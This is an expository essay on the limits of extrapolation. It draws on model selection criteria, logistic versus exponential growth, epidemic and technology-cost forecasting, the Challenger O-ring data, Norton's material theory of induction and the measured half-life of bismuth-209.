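N(t) = 100 × 2^t + c × t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)(t − 4)(t − 5)(t − 6)

In each year from 0 to 6, one factor in the second term is zero, which makes the whole term zero, so the curve passes exactly through the count. If *c* is −0.1, the curve stays within ten bicycles of the doubling curve throughout those years. It then gives 41,920 bicycles in year 10, where doubling gives 102,400, and a negative number in year 13. If *c* is 0.1, it gives 162,880 in year 10. Infinitely many values of *c* fit the counts, and more data would not remove the problem, because we could add a factor for each new count.

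Nobody would forecast from such a curve. The usual reason is that it is needlessly complicated, and statisticians have tried to turn this preference for simplicity into a rule.

### Akaike's criterion

Real data contain errors, so a forecaster rarely wants a curve that passes through every point. A flexible curve can fit the data more closely by following the errors, but it then predicts new data less accurately. Statisticians call this overfitting. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike published a criterion that corrects for it, and in 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used the criterion to explain why simpler theories often make more accurate predictions.

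The criterion measures fit by likelihood, the probability that a curve, together with an assumption about the size of the errors, gives to the data. The forecaster takes several families of curves and finds the member of each with the highest likelihood. She then gives each family the score

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

and chooses the family with the highest score. Suppose a straight line, with two parameters, has a log-likelihood of −20, and a more flexible curve with six parameters has −18. Their scores are −22 and −24, so she chooses the line even though the other curve fits better.

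A theorem justifies subtracting exactly one unit per parameter. Suppose the family contains the true curve. Compared with that curve, fitting a parameter raises the log-likelihood of the old data by half a unit on average. It lowers the log-likelihood of new data by half a unit on average, because the fitted value is slightly wrong. The fit therefore looks one unit too good for each parameter. Under certain technical conditions, subtracting that unit makes the score accurate, on average, as an estimate of how well the fitted curve will do on new data.

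In the theorem, "new data" means data from a repetition of the same experiment, as Myrvold and Harper (2002) point out in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*. If the engineer could live through years 0 to 6 again with different random errors, she could use the criterion to judge which family to expect to do best in those same years. She couldn't rely on it for year 20. Forster (2002), in *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science*, accepts that Akaike's explanation covers only what he calls interpolative accuracy.

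Myrvold and Harper give an example with 100 data points, where *x* is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1 and *y* scatters, with a variance of 1, around the bell-shaped curve 10 × exp(−x²). They fit sums of the functions 1, sin(πx), cos(πx), sin(2πx), cos(2πx) and so on. Five terms tend to fit well, and adding more leads to overfitting. Outside the interval, the five-term curve fails badly because each of its terms repeats every 2 units. The curve must therefore be as high at *x* = 2 as at *x* = 0, which is about 10, while the true curve has fallen to 0.18. This family of functions isn't contrived, and engineers use it all the time. But all its members repeat, and data from one interval 2 units long can't show whether the true curve does.

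The criterion can also fail between the data points. In another example, Myrvold and Harper fit a fourth-degree polynomial closely to the distances and orbital periods of the six planets known to Newton. The polynomial would predict new measurements of the same six planets better than Kepler's law, under which the period is proportional to the distance to the power 3/2. But the polynomial would be much less reliable for a body at some other distance.

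They prefer Kepler's law because Newton linked it to an inverse-square force. With such a force, each planet's orbit yields an estimate of the acceleration towards the sun at any distance we choose. At seven times the earth's distance, the six estimates nearly agree, running from 0.8055 to 0.8120 in the same units. The exponent in Kepler's law therefore measures something about the force that moves the planets, while the coefficients of the polynomial describe only the shape of a curve. Astronomers later tested the law on Halley's comet, which covers a much wider range of distances than the planets do, and Clairaut successfully predicted its return in 1759.

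### Criteria that depend on the point to be predicted

Statisticians can adjust Akaike's approach to account for how far a prediction lies from the data. In *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, Van Ommen (2015) observes that the usual criterion assesses how well a curve would predict new outputs at the same inputs as in the data. Most statisticians write this criterion as −2 times the log-likelihood plus a penalty of 2*k* for *k* parameters, and choose the curve with the lowest total. Van Ommen replaces the penalty with *k* + κ, where κ depends on how far the inputs where predictions are needed lie from those in the data. He calls the general version XAIC, and the version for a single input FAIC, for "focused".

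For a straight line with errors of known size, κ at a point *x* is

κ = 1 + (x − mean of the inputs)² / (variance of the inputs)

The engineer's inputs are the years 0 to 6, which have mean 3 and variance 4. Suppose she fits a curve to the logarithms of her counts and must choose between a straight line, which assumes a constant doubling time, and a parabola, which lets it change.

| Penalty | Straight line | Parabola |
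|---|---|---|
| Akaike's, for any year | 4 | 6 |
| FAIC, to predict year 3 | 3 | 5.3 |
| FAIC, to predict year 10 | 15.3 | 185 |

Under Akaike's criterion, the parabola needs to fit only 2 units better on this scale to be chosen. Under FAIC, it needs an advantage of about 170 units if the forecast is for year 10, because a small error in the parabola's estimated bend becomes a very large error four years beyond the last count.

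Van Ommen's simulations show the same tendency. In one, the true function was the absolute value of *x*, the 100 data points clustered around zero, and the candidates were polynomials of degree 0 to 6. FAIC selected an average degree of about 5.6 at *x* = 0, but only about 0.5, between a constant and a straight line, at *x* = 4, well outside most of the data. Akaike's criterion selected about 5.4 regardless of the point. But FAIC predicted slightly worse than Akaike's criterion in two of four experiments with several input variables.

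These criteria formalize the advice to use simpler curves further from the data. But the derivation assumes that the family of curves contains the true one, at the new inputs as well as the old ones, so κ measures only how uncertain the parameters make the prediction. In the engineer's case, a straight line on the logarithmic scale scores much better than the alternatives for year 10, but it is still wrong if the city has a ceiling of 80,000 bicycles.

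All these methods also let the forecaster choose the families, and if her choice is unrestricted, she can defeat the methods. She could fit a curve with six parameters, then declare a new "family" whose only member is that fitted curve. This family has no adjustable parameters, so it keeps the close fit and incurs no penalty. Forster and Sober noticed this problem themselves. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* (2022) concludes that weighing fit against simplicity gives good results only for models that we have some positive reason to consider apart from the current data. John Norton similarly argues in *Model Selection* that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. If he is right, a forecaster who prefers a straight line has to know something about the underlying process that makes a straight line likely.

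### Exponential or logistic

The bicycle curves with the seven factors were artificial, but forecasters regularly face a choice between two ordinary curves that fit equally well. On an exponential curve, a quantity *y* always grows at the same rate *r*. On a logistic curve with ceiling *K*, it grows at the rate

r(1 − y/K)

When a logistic curve reaches 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by 1%, and at 5% of the ceiling it has fallen by 5%. A doubling time that began at twelve months is a little over twelve and a half months at 5% of the ceiling, and about thirteen months and ten days at 10%. Yet an exponential at 5% of the ceiling would reach it in fewer than four and a half more doublings.

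The table compares three curves for the city that all begin with 100 bicycles and an initial growth rate of one doubling a year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 128,000 | Ceiling of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 399 | 399 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,581 | 1,571 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 6,100 | 5,933 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 21,347 | 19,412 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 56,914 | 44,937 |
| 15 | 3,276,800 | 123,192 | 78,096 |

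In year 6 the two logistic curves are about 5% and 7% below the exponential. The register could easily be off by that much if it misses some bicycles and counts others twice. The engineer could also bring a logistic even closer to her counts by slightly raising its starting growth rate. But by year 15 the exponential gives more than 25 times as many bicycles as either logistic. Whether the charging network will fail also depends on which logistic is right. With a ceiling of 128,000, registrations pass 100,000 shortly after year 12, and with a ceiling of 80,000 they never do.

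Early data thus determine the growth rate fairly well but the ceiling hardly at all. Epidemiologists face this problem when they forecast the final number of cases in an outbreak. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point, where the number of new cases stops rising. The study recommends using outside knowledge to estimate the turning point. The mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce in Brazil from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May.

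*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak around Toronto, reports that its method could detect turning points five to ten days after they happened. With data up to 25 May, one day after the last turning point, the method estimated the maximum number of cases in the second phase at 223, with an interval from 200 to 247. With data up to 6 June, the estimate was 249, just above the earlier interval, and the new interval ran from 247 to 250.

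### The turning point of an epidemic

A curve that bends does not always have a ceiling nearby. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this with a model of COVID-19 in Spain, and the journal PNAS published the work later that year as *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*. Their model has susceptible, confined, infected, and recovered or dead people. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*. At the start, each infected person infects R₀ others on average. As the lockdown takes hold, this number falls towards

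R₀ × p / (p + q)

If the limit is below 1, infections peak and then decline. If it is above 1, the curve still bends downward for a while, but then infections grow exponentially again at a lower rate, until the disease begins to run out of people to infect. A forecaster can't tell from the bend alone which of these will happen.

Castro and colleagues used a Bayesian method to fit the model to Spain's daily figures from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model fitted these figures well. It gave a 26% probability that the lockdown would bring infections to a peak and a 74% probability that it would only slow them down. The peak came around 18 April.

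This result doesn't refute the model, which gave it a probability of 26%. Conditions also changed when Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. But anyone who had reported only the most probable outcome would have been wrong, and fitting a logistic curve would have meant assuming a peak from the outset. The preprint criticizes logistic and similar curves for this reason, since they can't represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping.

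Passing the peak only partly reduced the uncertainty. With data up to 9 May, estimates of when Spain would have fewer than 1,000 active cases still ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October. The real figures diverged from the most likely forecast after about two weeks.

Spain was missing many infections, so Castro and colleagues tested whether poor data explained the wide range of possible futures. They used their own model to generate artificial figures, complete and free of errors, with parameters under which the lockdown fails. When they fitted the model to the growing phase, the range was still wide, though the fit correctly favored failure, giving the lockdown only a 3% chance of success. They also found that using more days of data did not always narrow the range.

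The epidemic is in some ways easier to forecast than a technological trend. Epidemiologists know how infection works, have many earlier outbreaks to compare, and know that an outbreak must eventually run out of people to infect. Forecasters who fit an S-shaped curve to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete have much less knowledge of this kind to help them estimate where the curve will level off.

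### The quantity matters as much as the curve

The choice of quantity to measure can change a forecast as much as the choice of curve. Suppose a program that transcribes speech gets 40% of words wrong in its first year, then 30%, 20% and 10% in the next three. The same results look different if we count the average number of words it transcribes per mistake.

| Year | Words wrong | Words per mistake |
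|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 |

The share of wrong words falls along a straight line that reaches zero in year 4. The same forecast, measured in words per mistake, is a hyperbola, 10/(4 − t), that reaches infinity in that year. Someone who had seen only the right-hand column would be unlikely to choose that curve. They might notice that the number had just doubled, from 5 to 10, and expect it to double again to 20, which would mean 5% of words wrong in year 4 instead of none. Someone else might extend a straight line through the last two numbers to 15 words per mistake, or about 6.7% of words wrong.

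Each of these forecasters could claim to have used the simplest curve. Whether a curve is straight depends on the measure, just as the choice of language determines whether "green" or "grue" has to be defined by reference to a time. Taking logarithms doesn't settle which curve is simplest, because it only replaces one measure with another.

To choose between the measures, we would have to know how the program improves. If each year's work removes mistakes from a fixed list of common ones, the share of wrong words is the better measure, and it should keep falling in a straight line until the list runs out. If each year's work halves the remaining mistakes, words per mistake will double every year, but the figures of 40%, 30% and 20% don't support this.

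The engineer must similarly choose whether to plot the number of electric bicycles or the share of people who don't own one. While ownership is rare, that share stays close to 100%, and a straight line through it would predict that almost nobody will own an electric bicycle in year 10. If registrations grow by persuasion, the number of bicycles is the better measure at first, and the share of non-owners becomes important later.

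## How error grows with distance from the data

Forecasts become less certain the further they go from the data, even when the forecaster has chosen the right quantity and the right family of curves. Statisticians can calculate part of this uncertainty and usually report it as a prediction interval, a range that should contain a new observation with a stated probability, such as 95%.

### The prediction interval for a straight line

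Suppose a forecaster has fitted a straight line by least squares to *n* observations and wants to predict a new one at the input x₀. The standard error of her prediction is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where the xᵢ are the observed inputs, x̄ is their mean, and *s* is the typical distance of the observations from the line. The 1 represents the scatter of the new observation itself, which would remain even if she knew the line exactly. The term 1/n represents uncertainty about the height of the line in the middle of the data, and it shrinks as she collects more observations. The last term represents uncertainty about the slope. A slightly wrong slope hardly matters near the middle of the data, but the error it causes grows with every step away from there.

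Suppose the engineer's seven bicycle counts scatter around the doubling curve with *s* = 0.05 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, so a typical count is about 12% too high or too low. Her inputs are the years 0 to 6. Their mean is 3, and their squared distances from it add up to 28. With only seven counts, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors to each side of the line.

| Year | Sum under the root | Standard error | Forecast | 95% interval |
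|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 0.14 + 0 | 0.053 | 800 | 580 to 1,100 |
| 10 | 1 + 0.14 + 1.75 | 0.085 | 102,400 | 62,000 to 169,000 |
| 30 | 1 + 0.14 + 26.04 | 0.261 | 107 billion | 23 billion to 500 billion |

Year 3 is inside the range of the data, and the slope adds nothing to the error there. In year 10 the interval is wider, but still only about nine months of growth in either direction. By year 30 nearly all the error comes from the slope, and from then on the total error grows almost in proportion to the distance from the data.

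The interval for year 30 is absurd, since even its lower end would give one city nearly three electric bicycles for every person on earth. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that a straight line on the logarithmic scale holds at every distance. If the city has a ceiling of 80,000 bicycles, the true count in year 30 is far below the interval. In the discussion printed with Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), the statistician David Spiegelhalter described a real case in which a regional health authority used a straight line to project its 1995 gonorrhoea rate and got about −12 per 100,000 people, with a range from −28 to 3.

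### Shocks that accumulate

The formula also assumes that each observation departs from the line independently of the others. That is reasonable for measurement errors, but many real disturbances last. If a factory finds a way to make solar panels 20% more cheaply, the saving continues the following year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock:

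log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Every shock shifts all later costs. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and projects forward the average yearly change from the last *m* years. This average depends only on the first and last costs in that period, because the yearly changes add up to the difference between the two.

Her forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong because of new shocks or because she has misjudged the drift. If the shocks are independent and each has variance σ², then τ of them have a combined variance of τσ². Her estimate of the drift is off by the average of *m* past shocks, which has variance σ²/m. She repeats this error in each of the τ years, so it contributes τ²σ²/m. Together,

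error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The table uses 20 past changes. The last column comes from a second version of the model, in which 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. In both versions, σ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift.

| Years ahead | From new shocks (τ) | From misjudged drift (τ²/m) | Standard error | With carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
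| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5σ | 3.3σ |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 6.3σ | 8.6σ |
| 50 | 50 | 125 | 13.2σ | 18.0σ |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast extends as far forward as the data extend back. Beyond that, misjudged drift is the larger source. If a cost has a σ of 0.15 in natural logarithms, or yearly shocks of about 15%, then one standard error at 50 years (the last row) is a factor of about 7 with independent shocks and about 15 with the carry-over.

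### A test on 53 technologies

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond study a general version of Moore's law, in which each technology's cost falls exponentially at its own rate. In their data, the logarithm of cost fell by about 0.50 a year for transistors, 0.10 for solar modules, and less than 0.10 for most of the chemicals. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so a steeper trend does not make a forecast proportionately safer.

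They tested the error formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the forecasts with what happened. For each of 53 technologies, they used six years of costs at a time to predict every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the size of the technology's recent shocks so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as milk and memory chips.

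The errors grew with distance at about the rate the formula predicts. But when the shocks were assumed to be independent, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the actual ones. Assuming a carry-over of 63% gave a good match over the whole range of distances. Farmer and Lafond chose that figure because it matched, but there was no guarantee that a single figure would fit all twenty distances. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the cost records, they got only about 25%, and they think it unlikely that one value is right for every technology.

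This test has an advantage over the interval for a fitted line because it includes the errors that arose when some of the 53 trends changed direction or speed. A forecaster who uses it therefore makes some allowance for her model being wrong, provided that her technology resembles the ones tested. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop, so the test may make the method look better than it would have been in use. At the longest distances, progress also tended to be slower than predicted, although few records were long enough to show this. No forecast in the test went beyond 20 years, so anyone who applies the formula at 50 years is extrapolating the error as well as the trend.

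The price of solar modules, for example, fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price in 2030 and found that it would very probably keep falling, with about a 5% chance of being at or above its 2013 level. The size of the drop was less certain. With their rounded figures for drift and shocks, the middle forecast is about 15 cents per watt, and the 95% interval runs from 2 cents to about $1.20.

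Forecasters have also tried replacing time with a quantity that might explain the fall in cost. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units produced doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law in hindcasts, and Wright's did only slightly better. When Moore's law gave a large error, Wright's usually gave one of similar size in the same direction.

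### When good models disagree

Each of these calculations gives the error of a single model. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng study model dependence, which is how much the answer could change if the forecaster used another model that fits the data equally well.

They prove that the possible disagreement grows with distance. Take two models, *g*₁ and *g*₂, that give nearly the same value at the centre of the data. Suppose also that neither curve is ever steeper than some limit, *L*₁ for the first and *L*₂ for the second. As we move away from the centre, the first model can rise or fall by at most *L*₁ per unit of distance and the second by at most *L*₂. At a point *x*, then,

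|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to the centre of the data)

If both limits are 2, the models can differ by at most 4 at a distance of 1 and 40 at a distance of 10. Two particular models may stay much closer together. Still, looking harder for the best-fitting model doesn't help, because far from the data there are no observations to compare the models with. In one of King and Zeng's illustrations, a straight line and a quadratic curve are indistinguishable within the data, but further out the quadratic leaves the straight line's confidence interval.

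King and Zeng call a question an extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the data. With one variable, the hull is the range from the smallest observation to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a chart. With any number of variables, a point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of observed points, with no negative weights. Drawing the hull is impractical when there are many variables, but they found a way to check a single point by computer in seconds without drawing it.

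They applied the check to a data set that political scientists use to study the effects of democracy, which covers 5,814 country-years (one country in one year). They asked what would have happened if every full democracy had been an autocracy and every autocracy a full democracy, with everything else unchanged. Only 28.4% of these imagined cases were inside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because the data contain similar autocracies, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside. A researcher who estimates the effect of democracy from all these countries is therefore mostly extrapolating, perhaps without noticing.

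If time is one of the variables, every forecast about the future is outside the hull, so the check can't distinguish a forecast for next year from one for 2100. King and Zeng also measure how far a point is from the observations, as a share of the range of the data, which is more useful for forecasts. The result depends on which variables the researcher includes. Suppose the engineer describes her city by the share of residents who own an electric bicycle instead of by the year, and finds records from other cities where that share is already high. Her question may then be inside the hull, though she has to assume that her city will develop as those cities did. Forecasters of transformative AI can't do the same, because there are no records from places that already have it.

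A researcher who knows the correct form of the curve doesn't need the check. Usually, though, researchers are not certain of the form or whether it applies to the new situation, and *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a response to criticism of the method, recommends the check for those cases.

Even a forecaster who consults several models can underestimate the uncertainty. Draper describes how 43 economists and energy experts met in 1980 to forecast the price of oil. They ran ten leading economic models under twelve scenarios, but concentrated on one they considered a plausible middle case. Under that scenario, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39, and the spread between them implies a 90% interval from $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The interval reflected only the differences between models under a single scenario, and one of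 the neglected scenarios was rather like what happened.

Draper recommends giving each plausible model and scenario a probability and averaging their predictions with those weights. This usually widens the prediction interval, so that it better reflects the forecaster's uncertainty. It doesn't account for possibilities she never considered, because she gives them no weight.

### The launch of the *Challenger*

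On the unusually cold morning of 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the prediction the engineers had to make "enormous extrapolation". The 23 earlier flights had taken off at temperatures between 53°F and 81°F, and the forecast for this launch was 31°F.

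The night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers from NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, spent three hours discussing whether the cold would affect the O-rings. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the meeting from a 1989 article by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The participants looked at a chart of temperature against the number of damaged O-rings on each flight. The chart left out every flight without damage because someone had thought those flights contained no information about temperature. The remaining points formed a U shape. The coldest flight had the most damaged O-rings, but the warmest flight on the chart had two, and the participants concluded that the record showed no effect of temperature.

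The omitted flights make the effect visible. *Case study*, a chapter of an online statistics course, lists all 23 flights. Each of the four flights below 65°F had at least one incident in the boosters' main joints, while only three of the 19 warmer flights did. According to the same chapter, Thiokol's vice president of engineering first recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in the record. This amounted to advice not to extrapolate. A NASA manager objected, and the vice president then agreed that the data were inconclusive.

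Using the flight record available to the participants, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

A committee of the US National Research Council made a similar analysis and attached intervals to it. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* fits a curve to the probability *p* that hot gas erodes the first O-ring in a joint. With the joints tested at the higher pressure that NASA used in later flights, and temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the curve is

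ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17 × temperature

This gives erosion a probability of 0.13 at 60°F, 0.33 at 53°F and 0.95 at 31°F, where the 90% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.0. The committee was 90% confident that the coefficient of temperature was between −0.28 and −0.06, so it was reasonably sure that cold made erosion more likely but unsure by how much.

For O-ring erosion to destroy a shuttle, gas had to leak past the eroded first O-ring, and the second O-ring then had to erode and fail. No second O-ring had failed on an earlier flight, so the committee had no data on the last step and did not assign it a single probability. If an eroded second O-ring fails one time in four, the 90% interval for the failure of at least one of the six joints runs from 1% to about 12%. If it always fails, the interval runs from about 4% to 40%. The committee offered this analysis only to illustrate how to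 assess a risk.

Even these intervals are valid only if the fitted curve holds 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz criticize using such curves to extrapolate this way. They propose a model in which experts judge the strength of the temperature effect outside the data, so the probability depends on the experts' judgment as well as on the flights. No one could have calculated a reliable probability of disaster from the 23 flights.

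The participants did not need a precise estimate to decide. They could launch at 31°F or wait for a warmer day, so they only had to know which was safer and whether the difference was worth a delay. At the bottom of the committee's interval, half of the six joints would suffer erosion, more than on any earlier flight. If the curve is wrong and the effect of cold levels off below 53°F, the probability of erosion is still about 0.33 per joint, well over twice the figure for 60°F. Waiting is safer under all of these assumptions, even though they give very different numbers. Launching could have been as safe only if extreme cold protected the O-rings where moderate cold damaged them. Thiokol's engineers had reason to expect the opposite, since cold O-rings are harder and take longer to seal.

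The decision was also easy because a delay mattered so little compared with seven lives. Oil investors in the early 1980s had a harder decision, because whether a new well would pay for itself depended on the price of oil. They might have chosen to drill at $39 a barrel but not at $13.

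## Facts that license a long extrapolation

Some extrapolations are safe even far beyond the data. In 2003 physicists counted atomic decays for a few days and calculated how long it will take half the atoms in a piece of bismuth to decay. Physicists accept their answer, which is more than a billion times the age of the universe. But nobody should trust a curve of bicycle registrations for even thirty years. John Norton's material theory of induction helps explain the difference, because it makes the strength of an inference depend on facts about its subject.

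### Bismuth and wax

Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) compares two inferences of the same form, "some As are B, therefore all As are B". The first infers that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the second infers that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. Chemistry textbooks routinely rely on inferences like the first, often from a few measurements, but the second is fragile.

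The difference is in the chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. The fact about elements makes a certain kind of induction reasonable in one domain, so it is a licensing fact, or what Norton calls a material postulate. It licenses conclusions about melting points but not about the shapes of samples. It also has exceptions, since sulphur has several solid forms that melt at different temperatures.

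Norton claims that all inductions get their strength in this way, and that no rule of induction works in every domain. Requiring the As to be uniform doesn't repair the rule about As and Bs, because without mentioning elements or mixtures we can only explain "uniform" as meaning that the rule works for those As. He rejects the Uniformity Principle for a similar reason. Most features of the world vary from place to place, so the principle is false if it covers all of them, and if it covers only some, it doesn't specify which. Combining every licensing fact into one principle wouldn't help either, because anyone who used it would still have to pick out the part about their own subject.

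The theory also distinguishes two ways a prediction can fail. In *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, Norton imagines a place where every winter on record has been snowy. If the climate there is stable, it is reasonable to expect snow next winter, though an unusual year may prove us wrong. If the climate is warming, the record no longer licenses the prediction, and making it with the same confidence would be a mistake even if snow then fell. A single failed forecast therefore does not show that the forecaster reasoned badly.

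### How to continue 1, 3, 5, 7

Norton's other main example is the series 1, 3, 5, 7. It could continue with the odd numbers (9, 11, 13) or the odd primes (11, 13, 17). It could also continue with 2, 7, 7, since the decimal digits of 359/2,645 begin 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 7, 7. Without background facts, we have no reason to prefer any of these continuations.

Galileo found the same series in his work on falling bodies. In successive equal intervals of time, a body falls distances in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. He also held that the ratios are the same whatever the length of the interval. If we double the interval, the odd numbers give distances of 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 7 = 12 and 9 + 11 = 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. If the series instead continued after 7 with the primes 11 and 13, the third distance would be 24, and the ratio would change to 1 to 3 to 6.

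Norton reports a proof that the condition leaves only one family of laws, in which the distance fallen in interval number *t* is proportional to

tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ

for some positive number *p*. The second distance divided by the first is then 2ᵖ − 1. Since Galileo's ratio was 3, *p* must be 2, and the formula becomes 2t − 1, which gives the odd numbers. With this licensing fact, the first two measurements are enough to determine the whole infinite series.

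The fact that licenses an extrapolation also holds only over a limited range. By the odd-number rule, a skydiver who falls 4.9 metres in the first second would fall 583 metres in the sixtieth second alone. In reality, air resistance brings the skydiver close to a constant speed of about 55 metres per second. The rule fits the first few seconds very well, but we couldn't tell from those distances how soon it would fail.

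### The regress of licensing facts

Chemists learned that samples of an element are alike by examining some samples and generalizing. This was also an induction, so on Norton's account it needed its own licensing fact, which needed another. Hume's dilemma therefore seems to arise again one step earlier.

In his 2003 article, Norton replied that this regress is neither infinite nor demonstrably harmful. Scientists trace one fact back to others whenever they give reasons. By contrast, someone who justifies a general rule of induction by its past successes needs a second rule to generalize from them, then a third to justify the second, and nobody actually reasons like this. Norton left open where the chains of reasons end, but thought they might end in plain facts of experience.

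Norton (2021), in a draft chapter titled *The Problem of Induction*, answers three versions of the objection:

- **Licensing facts would have to become more and more general without end.** Norton answers that the facts of a mature science support one another in many directions, with no fixed order of generality.
- **Induction could never begin, because the first inference would need a fact more general than anything yet known.** He answers that scientists can assume such a fact provisionally and look for evidence for it later.
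- **The chains of support would eventually run in circles.** He accepts that they do, but argues that a circle does harm only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined, and that scientists correct such faults as they find them.

A critic who doubts the whole network of facts at once can remain unpersuaded. Norton can reply that he relies on no universal rule for Hume to attack, but the critic doubts that the facts will continue to hold, as Hume did about the hidden power of bread. Norton's reply seems incomplete on that point.

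Norton's theory is stronger as advice. A chemist can find out whether a substance is an element, but nobody can directly check the reliability of a rule like "some, therefore all". Norton says that basing an inference on a fact instead of a rule moves the risk of error to the fact, where we can assess it and reduce it by learning more.

In *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, Reiss (2019) agrees that no universal rule of induction works, but denies that facts alone justify inductive inferences. He identifies six other types of background information that scientists use. Facts are true by definition, but scientists also draw conclusions from theories that may be false and from idealizations they know to be false. Social scientists, for instance, often assume that people are perfectly rational. Reiss also argues that inductive inference has a normative side that Norton's theory leaves out.

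Reiss's point about idealizations matters for forecasting. The engineer might assume that each owner of an electric bicycle persuades exactly one other person a year to buy one. Real owners vary, but the assumption may be accurate enough to forecast next year's total, though not the total in year 10.

### The half-life of bismuth-209

Bismuth-209 is the only naturally abundant form of bismuth, and textbooks long listed it as the heaviest atom that never decays. Theorists had predicted that it decays by emitting an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons). Science News' *Not even bismuth-209 lasts forever* reports that Pierre de Marcillac and his colleagues in Orsay, France, found these decays by chance while searching for dark matter with detectors that contained bismuth. A routine check for contamination showed an alpha decay that no reference table listed.

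The two detector crystals held about 31 and 62 grams of bismuth and were kept at 0.02 degrees above absolute zero. Each decay warmed a crystal slightly and produced a flash of light. Alpha particles produce much less light than other radiation of the same energy, so the physicists could tell the two apart. They recorded 128 alpha-particle events over five days, according to Physics World's *Bismuth breaks half-life record for alpha decay*. A review, *Experimental searches for rare alpha and beta decays* (2019), gives the resulting half-life as (1.9 ± 0.2) × 10¹⁹ years.

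A half-life is the time in which half the atoms decay. When the observation is far shorter than the half-life,

half-life = 0.693 × (number of atoms) × (time observed) / (number of decays)

The 93 grams of bismuth contained about 2.7 × 10²³ atoms, and five days is 0.0137 years. With 128 decays, the formula gives a half-life of about 2.0 × 10¹⁹ years, assuming both crystals ran for all five days and detected every decay. A random count of this size typically varies by about 11 (the square root of 128), or 9%, which is close to the error the physicists reported.

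The physicists needed so little time because they had so many atoms. But observing many atoms can make up for a short observation time only if an atom's chance of decaying in any given year doesn't depend on its age. If one in 1,000 twenty-year-olds dies in a year, the same formula gives them a half-life of 693 years, which is absurd because people become more likely to die as they age.

The chance that a bismuth-209 nucleus will decay in a given year doesn't depend on how old it is. In 1928 George Gamow, and independently Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, explained alpha decay by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. The chance of tunnelling depends on the barrier and the energy released, which are the same for every undisturbed bismuth-209 nucleus and don't change with time. Physicists have followed short-lived isotopes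 through many half-lives and seen them decay at the rate this predicts.

Theory supports the constant chance of decay much better than it predicts the half-life. The review gives half-lives from three methods of calculation, which range from 1.1 × 10¹⁸ to 2.0 × 10¹⁹ years. So the physicists had to measure the half-life by counting decays, and they had to identify what was decaying. The energy of the unexpected decays, 3,137 kiloelectronvolts, matched the energy that the decay of bismuth-209 should release. They still had to assume that the crystals were pure enough to rule out other sources.

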